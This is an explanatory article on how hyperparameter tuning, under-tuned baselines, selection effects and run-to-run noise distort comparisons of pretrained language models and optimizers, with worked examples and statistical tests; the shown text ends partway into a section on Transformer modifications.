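# Hyperparameter tuning in pretraining and the fair comparison of foundation models

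## What a pretraining comparison claims, and which settings lie behind it

Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before they train a machine-learning model, as opposed to the values the model learns from data. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how fast the model changes. Hyperparameter tuning is the search for good values of these settings. It matters for foundation models, the large neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, because researchers often rank them on differences of a few per cent, and better settings alone can change a result by that much. Someone who tunes a new method for weeks but runs the established one on old settings may credit the new method with an improvement that came from tuning.

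### Pretraining and how researchers score it

A foundation model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Small research models have a hundred million or so, and the largest have a trillion or more. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on broad data such as web pages and code, before any fine-tuning for a particular job. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of these training algorithms, writes the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

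L(θ) = −E [ Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ]

Here θ stands for all the parameters, p is the probability the model gives to the true token, the sum runs over the positions in a text, and E averages over the training data. Researchers usually divide by the number of tokens. A loss of 2.5 per token then means that the geometric average of the probabilities given to the true next token is about 8.2 per cent (e to the power −2.5). Lowering the loss to 2.46 raises this average to about 8.5 per cent.

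Validation loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it never trains on. It takes little compute to measure, and most pretraining comparisons rely on it, but it can be misleading. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it trained its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, warns that the lower loss doesn't make the Wikipedia model more capable. So researchers also use downstream benchmarks, which test capabilities such as question answering after pretraining.

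Validation loss and downstream benchmark scores mostly agree on which settings are best. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), settings chosen on validation loss also did well on benchmarks. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a small exception when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model eleven times with different learning rates and batch sizes. The run with the lowest loss came second on their benchmark average, with 27.9 against 28.0, a difference too small to mean much.

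Many papers convert the loss into a speedup, which is the amount of data the baseline (the established method) needs to reach a given loss divided by the amount the new method needs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven training algorithms this way. It fits a curve of the baseline's loss against the amount of data and uses the curve to estimate how much data the baseline would need to match each rival. Loss falls more slowly as data grows, so a small gap in loss can become a large speedup. The speedup also depends on the data-to-model ratio, the number of training tokens per parameter. Researchers often state this ratio as a multiple of the "Chinchilla optimum" of about 20, which a 2022 study found best for a fixed amount of computing.

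### The settings that a run fixes

The optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of text into a change in the parameters. AdamW has long been the standard one. In Ranganath's simplified form, a single step is

new θ = (1 − ηλ) θ − η m / (√v + ε)

The ingredients come from the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. The term m is a running average of recent gradients and v a running average of their squares, so dividing by √v scales each parameter's step to its own history. The letters η, λ and ε are hyperparameters, and a run fixes several others besides:

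- The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model at four rates. At 0.05 the loss blew up almost at once, at 0.0001 training crawled, and 0.0005 and 0.005 did about equally well.
- The schedule changes the learning rate over the run. A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly from its peak. A warmup–stable–decay schedule holds it constant and drops it in the last 10 to 20 per cent of training.
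- Warmup is the opening stretch, often 2,000 steps, in which the learning rate climbs from zero. Early on, the averages m and v are still inaccurate, and full-size steps can destabilise a large model.
- Weight decay, λ, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which keeps the parameters from growing without limit.
- Batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each step. Large batches give a steadier gradient and use the hardware better, but past some point the model needs more text in total to reach the same loss.
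- The optimizer's constants are ε, which keeps the division stable, and two numbers, β₁ and β₂, that set how far back the averages m and v reach. Developers rarely touch these. Llama 1 to 3 and DeepSeek's V1 to V3 share one set of values, according to Hugging Face.
- Gradient clipping caps the size of the gradient, so that one freak batch can't throw the model off course.
- Initialisation is the spread of the random numbers from which the parameters start. DeepSeek's models use a standard deviation of 0.006, and OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 use 0.02.
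- Data order is the sequence in which the model sees the text. In the code behind an optimizer named Sophia, Wen and colleagues found incomplete shuffling, and there AdamW's best learning rate was significantly lower than it is with fully shuffled text.

All of these, plus the implementation details, make up the recipe. One number, the seed, usually fixes the random choices within it, mainly the starting parameters and the data order. Runs that differ only in seed still finish with slightly different scores, and the spread of those scores is the noise floor.

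Published recipes differ widely. Among the open models that Hugging Face tabulates, batch sizes run from 2.3 million tokens for SmolLM3 to 128 million late in the training of MiniMax-01. Copying a strong model's recipe is common and often works, but the recipe's values suited someone else's data and hardware. Hugging Face adds that a learning rate may be an early choice that nobody revisited.

The settings also depend on one another. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) showed that for a fixed model and dataset, the best weight decay grows in proportion to the batch size, so doubling the batch size without changing the weight decay leaves a run poorly tuned. The best learning rate also depends on the batch size, and a common rule of thumb is to raise it with the square root of the batch size.

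### How a search works

Google's public tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, uses "trial" for one training run with one configuration and "search space" for the hyperparameters that may vary and the values each may take. The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of computing, used to search for one model's settings.

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Four learning rates and four batch sizes require 16 trials, which is manageable, but three values for each of eight settings require 6,561.

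Random search draws each trial's settings at random from the search space, and for most purposes it makes better use of a fixed number of trials than grid search. Usually only a few settings matter much, and nobody knows beforehand which. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 60 trials and six settings. A grid tests only about two values of each setting (the sixth root of 60), while random search tests 60 different values of each, including the few that matter.

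One-at-a-time search, or coordinate descent, starts from a reasonable recipe, varies one setting while holding the rest fixed, keeps the best value, and moves on to the next setting until no change helps. Wen and colleagues tuned all their optimizers this way and accepted a new value only if it cut the validation loss by more than 0.003. In their worked example for AdamW on a small model, the starting recipe gave a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup from 1,000 to 2,000 steps reduced it to 3.282, and then halving the batch size reduced it to 3.263, about one per cent below the starting loss. Loosening the gradient clipping next left the loss at 3.263.

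Because settings depend on each other, this method can stop at a recipe that no single change would improve, even though two changes together might, such as a larger batch and stronger weight decay.

Other searches use the results so far to choose the next trial. Bayesian optimization does this with an algorithm, and an experienced engineer does it by judgement. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) rate the engineer's method as the least reproducible, since two engineers will make different decisions.

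All of these tuning methods become too expensive as models grow. Allen-Zhu (2025) estimates in *Physics of Language Models* that training one 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip and costs roughly $100,000. Sixty random trials would therefore cost $6 million for each method compared, and the 6,561-trial grid would cost more than $650 million. Allen-Zhu instead trained each model at the two or three learning rates that had done best in a wider search.

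Wang and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size of their 1-billion-parameter model, over two stages of training, yet the search took about eleven times as much computing as a single run. They then used the same settings for a second architecture without tuning them again. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face spent 276,480 GPU-hours on the main run and another 161,280 on debugging and more than a hundred test runs, though the tests on the full-size model stopped at 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. Big companies also experiment at many scales before the final run, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

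At the largest model sizes, nobody searches the whole hyperparameter space. Developers tune a small model and carry the settings over, or tune one or two settings and copy the rest. They also tend to tune the method they are proposing more than the one they are trying to beat.

### Three claims behind one table

Suppose a paper introduces a new pretraining method and gives these validation losses. The numbers are invented.

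| | First trial | Best of 4 trials | Best of 12 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, published recipe | 2.52 | not run | not run |
| New method | 2.55 | 2.50 | 2.48 |

The abstract would report 2.48 against 2.52, an improvement of 1.6 per cent.

The narrowest claim of a pretraining comparison is that one trained model predicts the validation text better than another, and the table supports that claim. That may be enough for a reader who only wants to choose which of the two to download.

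Most papers are meant to support a larger claim, that the new method beats the baseline when each runs at its best. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, separate the two claims by distinguishing a model, which is one particular set of trained parameters, from a learning approach, which is the whole procedure that produced it. To test the difference, they compared an approach with itself. For each of seven text-labelling tasks, they trained 100,000 copies of the same network with different seeds and split them into two groups. They then repeatedly took the best of 50 runs from each group, as judged on development data, and compared the two winners on test data. On one English task, a standard significance test declared one winner better than the other in about 22 per cent of the comparisons. The winning model may well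 have been better, but that could not be evidence of a better approach, because both groups used the same one. These networks were much smaller than those in today's pretraining runs, but the gap between the two claims doesn't depend on size.

The second claim in the invented table fails because the baseline had only one trial, on a recipe chosen for another project, so nobody knows its best loss. The baseline may well be under-tuned, meaning that its settings fall well short of the best it could use. The new method's 2.48 also makes it look slightly better than it is, because the best of twelve noisy results is partly due to luck (the selection effect, or winner's curse).

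A third claim is that the method is better for someone with a given tuning budget, and the ranking can change with that budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each for two text classifiers, a simple logistic regression and a convolutional neural network. The simple model was the better choice with fewer than about 10 trials, and the neural network was better with more. Similarly, the baseline wins in the first column of the invented table, 2.52 to 2.55, but its cells for four and twelve trials are empty, so the methods can't be compared at those budgets. The order of the trials is partly luck, so Dodge and colleagues average over it and plot the expected best score from a search of n trials against n. They call this curve expected validation performance.

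A shared-recipe comparison runs both methods on identical settings. This removes the difference in tuning effort, but it doesn't establish which method is better at its best, because the shared settings may suit one method more than the other. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares pretraining datasets this way and describes its results as performance under one shared recipe, not as the best attainable from each dataset. Per-method tuning, a separate search for each method, comes closer to comparing the methods at their best but takes much more compute.

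Suppose the invented baseline gets the same twelve trials and reaches 2.49. The search then accounts for 0.03 of the reported gain of 0.04, and the method for 0.01, before any allowance for noise. If the baseline reached 2.47 instead, the ranking would flip. The published table is consistent with either outcome, so when margins are this small, a comparison needs to separate the gain due to the method from the gain due to the search.

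## How a small search shifts a reported result

Hyperparameter search can widen the reported gap between two models in two ways. The model with more trials usually gets closer to its best settings, so part of the gap comes from the other model's poorer tuning. More trials also give more chances of a lucky run, and the paper reports the best run. These effects need different remedies, and a single comparison can suffer from both.

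### Three parts of a reported gap

Take a benchmark on which higher scores are better. Each configuration of a method has an expected score, which is its average over many seeds. Somewhere in the search space lies the configuration with the highest expected score, and a search rarely lands exactly on it. The shortfall is how far the expected score of the chosen configuration lies below that of the best one. The selection effect is how far, on average, the reported score of the winning run lies above the expected score of its own configuration. For each method,

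reported score = best expected score − shortfall + selection effect

Subtracting the baseline's line from the new method's gives

reported gap = true gap + (baseline's shortfall − new method's shortfall) + (new method's selection effect − baseline's selection effect)

The true gap is the difference between the two methods when each runs at its best. The equation describes averages, and any one comparison also contains noise. For validation loss, where lower is better, the same equation holds if the gap is the baseline's loss minus the new method's.

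In a hypothetical example, a new method is 0.1 points better than the baseline when both use their best settings. Its developers ran 20 trials, came within 0.1 points of its best result and gained 0.3 points from luck. They ran the baseline once, with a published recipe that falls 0.6 points short of its best result, and gained nothing from luck. The reported gap is then 0.1 + (0.6 − 0.1) + (0.3 − 0) = 0.9 points, nine times the true gap.

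If the developers rerun their winning configuration with fresh seeds and report the average, the 0.3 points of luck disappear, but the gap is still 0.6 because the baseline is still under-tuned. If they instead give the baseline 20 trials too, both extra terms shrink, and they cancel on average if the two searches are equally hard and equally noisy. Adding seeds therefore doesn't correct for an under-tuned baseline, even though it makes the comparison look more careful.

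A longer search reduces the shortfall, which can't fall below zero, while the selection effect keeps growing. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues compare three ways of estimating expected validation performance. None of the three shows how much of a rising curve comes from better settings and how much from luck.

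### How much luck the best of n runs contains

The selection effect is easiest to calculate when every configuration in the search is equally good. Suppose the scores of n runs are normally distributed with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score of run i is then μ + σZᵢ, where Zᵢ is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The best score is μ plus σ times the largest Zᵢ, so on average it exceeds μ by σ times the expected value of the largest Zᵢ.

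The largest of n independent values lies below z only if all of them do. If Φ(z) is the probability that one standard normal value lies below z, the probability for all n is Φ(z)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest value, n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the normal density. Its average is

mₙ = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

with the integral running over all values of z. The selection effect is mₙσ. For two runs the integral comes to 1/√π, or about 0.56, and for larger n a computer can evaluate it numerically. The last column of the table converts mₙ into points for a benchmark on which the seed standard deviation is 0.21.

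| Trials (n) | Expected maximum, in standard deviations (mₙ) | Average gain from luck if σ = 0.21 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.53 |

If a new method has no effect, but a researcher trains it 20 times with different seeds and compares the best run with a single baseline run, the method appears to gain 0.39 points on average. It also beats the baseline about 95 per cent of the time, because all 21 runs come from the same distribution and the baseline's run has only a 1 in 21 chance of being the highest.

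Four trials give more than half the gain from 20, and going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.14 points. A researcher who tries a few learning rates for the new method but does not tune the baseline's therefore gives the new method a sizeable advantage.

With 20 trials on each side, the selection effects cancel on average. The difference between the two best scores still has a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, so a gap of 0.1 points isn't meaningful.

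Real configurations differ in quality, which makes the selection effect smaller. If their expected scores are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the best of n observed scores is mₙ√(σ² + τ²) above the average configuration, and luck accounts for a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that distance. With σ = 0.21 and τ = 0.63, the best of 20 is about 1.24 points above the average, of which 0.12 is luck and 1.12 is a real improvement in settings.

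Early in a search, the trials cover a wide range of settings that differ a lot in quality, so the best trial wins mostly because its settings are better. Later, the researcher narrows the search to a region where all settings work about equally well, and extra trials improve the best result mainly by luck.

If a run wins because of lucky starting parameters, its model is better, even though its method isn't. A model can also win because the particular evaluation examples happen to favor it, and that advantage does not carry over to other data.

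Researchers guard against luck in the evaluation data by choosing settings on a validation set and reporting the score on a separate test set. van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning directly on the test set, using two small image datasets, MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, and three language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Tuning on the test set inflated scores, but the inflation was often small compared with other sources of noise, and in many cases the search picked the same model as it did with a validation set. The ranking of models stayed essentially the same.

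When everybody tunes in the same way on a benchmark, the selection effects are similar and largely cancel when one score is subtracted from another. They cancel less when a paper gives its own method 20 trials and the baseline a single trial. Luck with the random seed also matters in pretraining. Allen-Zhu describes architecture comparisons at a typical academic scale (1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens) as often dominated by noise and randomness.

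### One learning rate and a speedup of nearly two

A formula gives the effect of luck, but the size of the shortfall depends on how bad the inherited settings are, so someone has to run the search to measure it. Wen and colleagues ran that search for a recipe that several optimizer papers had used for their AdamW baselines on models of about 100 million parameters. The recipe came from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and its peak learning rate was 0.0006.

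Wen and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter model with AdamW at a learning rate of about 0.0006 and again at 0.008, about 13 times as high. The higher rate gave a nearly twofold speedup without changing the optimizer.

Papers proposing the optimizers Mars, Cautious AdamW and FOCUS, among others, had claimed speedups of 2 over AdamW. Raising a single hyperparameter in the baseline sped it up by about as much, so poor tuning of the baseline alone could explain nearly the whole reported gap. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, none exceeded a speedup of 1.4.

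Even a careful developer can end up with a weak baseline. Sophia's developers, who also claimed a twofold speedup for their optimizer, did tune AdamW's peak learning rate, but on incompletely shuffled text, which favours a lower rate. In code that shuffles fully, such a rate makes the baseline's loss fall more slowly than it could, but the curve is still smooth, so the problem doesn't show.

Wen and colleagues also varied the best AdamW recipe they found for the 130-million-parameter model, changing one setting at a time and recording the final loss. The table shows a selection of these runs, which all used the same amount of text.

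| Setting | Best value | Changed to | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3.529 |
| Learning rate | 0.008 | 0.004 | 3.550 |
| Learning rate | 0.008 | 0.016 | 3.538 |
| Learning rate | 0.008 | 0.032 | 7.781 |
| Batch size (sequences) | 128 | 256 | 3.611 |
| Warmup (steps) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3.575 |
| Warmup (steps) | 2,000 | 500 | 7.452 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0 | 3.545 |
| ε | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.531 |

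Doubling the batch size raises the loss by 0.082, or 2.3 per cent, which is larger than many gains that papers report. Halving the learning rate raises it by 0.6 per cent. Changing ε by a factor of ten billion raises it by only 0.002, which is below the study's 0.003 threshold for a real difference. A short search can therefore recover most of a shortfall if it covers the right two or three settings, whereas even a long search recovers almost nothing if it covers the wrong ones.

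Overly aggressive settings also did more damage than overly cautious ones. A learning rate four times too high ruined the run, as did a warmup four times too short, but a learning rate of half the best value did only mild damage. This may help explain why overly cautious settings survive in published recipes. A developer notices and fixes a run that fails, but a run that ends 0.6 per cent worse than it could have looks normal.

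New methods can also be poorly tuned. On a 520-million-parameter model, Wen and colleagues ran Soap, one of the stronger rivals to AdamW, at twice its best learning rate. Soap then did worse than Mars, although it beats Mars when both use their best settings. An inherited or hastily chosen setting can therefore hide a real improvement or create a false one.

### Rankings that changed after retuning

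The problem is older than large language models. In the mid-2010s the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Newer designs seemed to have beaten it, including the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by an automated search over architectures.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned all three models with an automatic tuner at Google. It adjusted the learning rate, weight decay, several kinds of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and the split of parameters between word representations and the rest of the model. Even with so few settings, the tuner needed thousands of trials to converge.

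The table gives test perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, for models of 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss per word, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Published result | Result after retuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last to first after retuning. It improved far more than the RHN, and Melis and colleagues thought this was most likely because the RHN's inventors had already tuned their own model more thoroughly, and they called such tuning nearly unavoidable while developing a model. NAS also had less to gain, because its published result already came from a grid search. The last column shows roughly how far each published result had fallen short.

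Melis and colleagues also searched unevenly, trying the LSTM at three depths and the other two architectures at one depth each. The LSTM's 58.3 is the best of its three results. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, which is a tie because Melis and colleagues regard only gaps of about 1.0 as robust. The LSTM clearly caught up with NAS, but the evidence that it overtook NAS on this dataset is weak. Its lead over the RHN is safer.

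The effect of reusing settings is easier to see on a second dataset, WikiText-2, where earlier papers had usually kept settings tuned on the Penn Treebank. With such settings, a one-layer LSTM of 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 76.3, behind the RHN at 75.6 and NAS at 69.8, both with settings tuned for WikiText-2. After a search on WikiText-2, the same LSTM reached 65.9 and beat both. On a third dataset, made of Wikipedia characters, the three architectures performed almost equally. None matched the best published RHN, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long.

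To find out how much of the gain was luck, they retrained the winning configurations from scratch with new seeds. The tuner's best runs were about one standard deviation better on validation data than the average of the reruns. If 1,000 configurations were equally good, the best run would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so most of the tuner's trials can't have been close to the best. The noise from retraining was about 0.4 points of perplexity on the Penn Treebank, while the published LSTM fell short by more than ten points, so under-tuning mattered some 25 times as much as luck in this case.

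Other researchers reached the same conclusion about the LSTM at about the same time. Merity and colleagues got a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank with a carefully regularised LSTM. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) then obtained state-of-the-art results on both word-level and character-level datasets with a similarly plain recurrent baseline.

The next well-known case involved BERT, Google's Transformer model for language understanding. In 2019 another group retrained it under the name RoBERTa, short for a robustly optimized BERT approach, and got stronger results. Dodge and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a larger budget for hyperparameter tuning. RoBERTa also trained for longer and on more text, so the difference between the two models doesn't show exactly how much BERT lost from limited tuning. Still, the case shows that a retuned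 baseline can be a research result in itself, and can change how much credit later architectures deserve for beating the original.

Later studies of optimizers have mostly had similar results. According to Wen and colleagues, a 2021 re-evaluation by Schmidt and colleagues found that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups. They also report that a 2023 study of BERT and T5-like models by Kaddour and colleagues found AdamW still competitive when properly tuned. In 2025, Zhao, Morwani and colleagues compared five optimizers for language modelling across a range of model sizes and hyperparameters. All except SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the simplest, performed about equally well at their best. The effect also holds for larger models, where a retuned baseline with 8 billion parameters has beaten its published counterpart.

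Wen and colleagues found that several new optimizers still beat a tuned AdamW, though by less than their inventors claimed. Studies have repeatedly found that tuning the baseline shrinks the gap between methods and sometimes reverses their order.

The stakes are different in computational linguistics, where researchers train small language models to learn something about language. They may compare architectures to see which one learns a grammatical pattern more readily, then explain the difference by inductive bias, an architecture's built-in tendency to learn some patterns rather than others. For example, Chang and Bergen, in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tracked when LSTMs, BERT and GPT-2 learn each of more than 600 words from an inventory of children's vocabulary. They concluded that the models rely on word frequency far more than children do. They trained the models for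 a million steps with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001.

*On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics* (Ning, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replicated that study and two others (Hu and colleagues, 2020; Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) while varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some of the qualitative conclusions about the models' linguistic abilities and reversed the ranking of models. The original findings may therefore have reflected how well particular hyperparameters suited each model rather than what the architectures tend to learn.

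A reversal of this kind shows that the first ranking did not depend on the architectures alone. The new ranking may not be the right one, because it also depends on settings, and each model may still be some way from its best under either recipe.

Such a recipe can also spread from one study to the next. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) used exactly the same hyperparameters as Kuribayashi and colleagues for its Transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.01. Copying makes the two studies easier to compare, but if the settings favour one architecture, the second study repeats the bias of the first and seems to confirm its result. Limited compute is a weak reason to skip a search at this scale. All the training and evaluation took about 150 GPU-hours, so even a tenfold search would have used less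 than one per cent of the compute that Hugging Face used for tests and debugging for SmolLM3.

Ning and colleagues recommend that future studies report how performance varies across the whole range of configurations. Readers could then check whether one architecture leads at most settings or only at those the researchers happened to choose.

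## Measuring run-to-run noise before claiming a gain

A researcher can measure run-to-run noise by training one recipe several times and changing only the seed. A gain much larger than this noise probably comes from the method, while a gain of about the same size could come from the seed alone.

### The procedure

These steps work for validation loss and for benchmark scores.

1. Train the baseline several times with new seeds, at the model size and token budget of the planned comparison. Let the seed change both the starting parameters and the data order.
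2. Compute the standard deviation of the final scores.
3. Choose a statistical test and the number of runs before seeing how the new methods do.
4. Train the new methods and test each one against the baseline, with a stricter threshold if there are several.
5. Train the winner again with fresh seeds, and report the average of the fresh runs without the run that won.

Step 5 removes the selection effect, because nobody chose the fresh runs for their scores.

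### How large the noise is

Allen-Zhu trained a standard Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight random seeds. Accuracy varied between seeds by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, up to 3 points on BoolQ, where it answers yes/no questions, and 1 to 3 points on similar tasks. Results were noisier on tasks where the model writes out its answer. Accuracy varied by 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, where the model extracts facts from a document.

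If the 4 points on LAMBADA are the gap between the best and worst of the eight runs, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, because the range of eight normally distributed values averages 2.85 standard deviations. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a 2-point gain over the baseline on LAMBADA, with one run each, is very weak evidence that a new architecture is better.

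In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the open Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. This looks more stable than the previous result, but the two are compatible because a spread of a point or two is small compared with the differences between model sizes and large compared with those between rival architectures. Models with similar accuracy also gave different answers to individual questions, with agreement of only about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

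Two of the fifty runs, both at 410 million parameters, were outliers in which the training loss had spiked. Three seeds drawn at random from the ten at that size would miss both outliers about 47 per cent of the time. A noise floor estimated from three seeds can therefore be too low by chance, and formulas that assume a normal distribution don't account for the occasional bad run.

Validation loss is usually steadier than benchmark scores. *Pre-training under infinite compute* measured its noise on a model with 300 million parameters and 200 million training tokens, using five runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. If the two sources simply added up, the combined figure would be about 0.0105. Instead, either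 source alone produces nearly all the noise. (Five runs give only a rough standard deviation, so the three figures are not reliably different from each other.)

Training both models on the same text in the same order is a common precaution against run-to-run noise, but its benefit is limited because different starting parameters alone produce most of the variation. Allen-Zhu found the same on benchmarks, where scores still varied widely after the data order was fixed.

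Benchmark scores also vary more than loss between repeats of much larger runs. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training in a 4-bit number format at NVIDIA. They ran one recipe three times on each of two models, training to a trillion tokens each time. One model had 8 billion parameters, and the other had about 32 billion, of which 3.2 billion are active for any token. The final losses of the repeats differed by at most 0.06 per cent. Benchmark scores differed by up to 9.8 per cent of their value, with the largest difference on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, for the smaller model.

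Their new recipe cut the training-loss gap to higher-precision training by 0.24 percentage points on one model and 0.36 on the other, both several times the run-to-run noise. Only two of the twelve benchmark results they list changed by more than the results varied between repeated runs. They also warn that three runs may understate the noise.

### Cheaper estimates of the noise

Repeating whole runs is expensive, so researchers look for shortcuts. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added each document's web address to its text for the first 90 per cent of training. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, this raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 55.7 to 56.7, with one run per method. To estimate the noise, they ran the last 10 per cent of the baseline's training three times from the same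 checkpoint, using different data each time. The three runs scored 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1.

That figure is probably too low, because the three runs share their starting parameters and first 144 billion training tokens. They also separate when the model has little room left to change. By then the learning rate has fallen to about an eighth of its peak, and the last tenth of training accounts for only about 2 per cent of the learning rate summed over all steps. A loss spike in the first 90 per cent of training would have affected all three runs.

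Whether the standard deviation between runs is 0.1 or 0.2 matters for smaller gains. Gao and colleagues also tried selecting better training data, which scored 56.0, or 0.3 above the baseline. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.14, and 0.3 looks like a real gain. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, that figure rises to 0.28, and the gain is only about one standard deviation. The main gain of 1.0 would still be about 3.5 standard deviations, and the method behind it also helped at four model sizes and on three datasets, so it probably works.

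A second shortcut estimates noise from a single run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes taking the standard deviation of the benchmark score over the last few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This takes almost no extra compute, but the checkpoints share their starting parameters and nearly all their training data, so their scores may not reflect the differences between separate runs.

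A noise estimate can also be too high. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small model (about 51 million active parameters), including a new optimizer, extra normalisation and a gate on the attention output. With only one run per configuration, Sengupta could not measure the noise directly, so he began with a standard method that infers it from the spread of the effects, assuming that most changes do nothing. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 for a single run.

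Sengupta repeated the configurations with a second seed and measured noise of 0.0036, less than a fifth of the standard method's estimate. Most of the changes had real effects, which the standard method had counted as noise. Only three of the five changes stood out against the inflated estimate, but extra normalisation also showed a benefit against the measured one.

Sengupta's design also used all 32 runs in every comparison, because each change was on in eight of the 16 configurations and off in the other eight. This lowered the margin for a significant difference to 0.0043, even after correction for 15 comparisons. However, the design can't fully separate the effect of one change from the interaction among the other four.

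### Choosing a test

Most significance tests divide the observed gap by the gap that noise would typically produce. Welch's t-test, a common choice when the two sides may have different amounts of noise, uses

t = (x̄ − b̄) / √(sₓ²/nₓ + s_b²/n_b)

where x̄ and b̄ are the average scores of the new method and the baseline, sₓ and s_b are their standard deviations, and nₓ and n_b are the numbers of runs. The result converts into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the method made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

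The t value needed for significance depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the noise estimate is based on. A standard deviation estimated from n runs has n − 1 degrees of freedom. With many runs, a t of about 2 is enough. With three runs, it takes 4.3, because so few runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation then extends from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. With ten runs, it narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

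The noise also determines how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run, then for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of δ, each side needs roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

runs, plus one or two when n is small. If σ is 0.21 points, a gain of 0.5 points takes about four runs on each side, and a gain of 0.1 points takes about 70.

Pooling the noise of several methods gives a better estimate with less compute. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and pools the seed variation of five of them. For its main averages, it counts a gap between two runs only if it is at least 2.8σ, where σ is the pooled standard deviation across seeds. This is about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. Pooling assumes that all the methods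 are about equally noisy.

A researcher who tests many methods also has to allow for the number of tests. If 19 methods do nothing and each is tested independently at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Holm's version applies that threshold to the smallest p-value and progressively looser ones to the rest. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the methods that pass, and it suits a screening stage that will be followed by fresh runs.

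### Most Transformer modifications still do not transfer

In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published modifications of the Transformer in one codebase, on a model of about 220 million parameters. Most of the claimed gains disappeared, and only about five modifications meaningfully improved performance.

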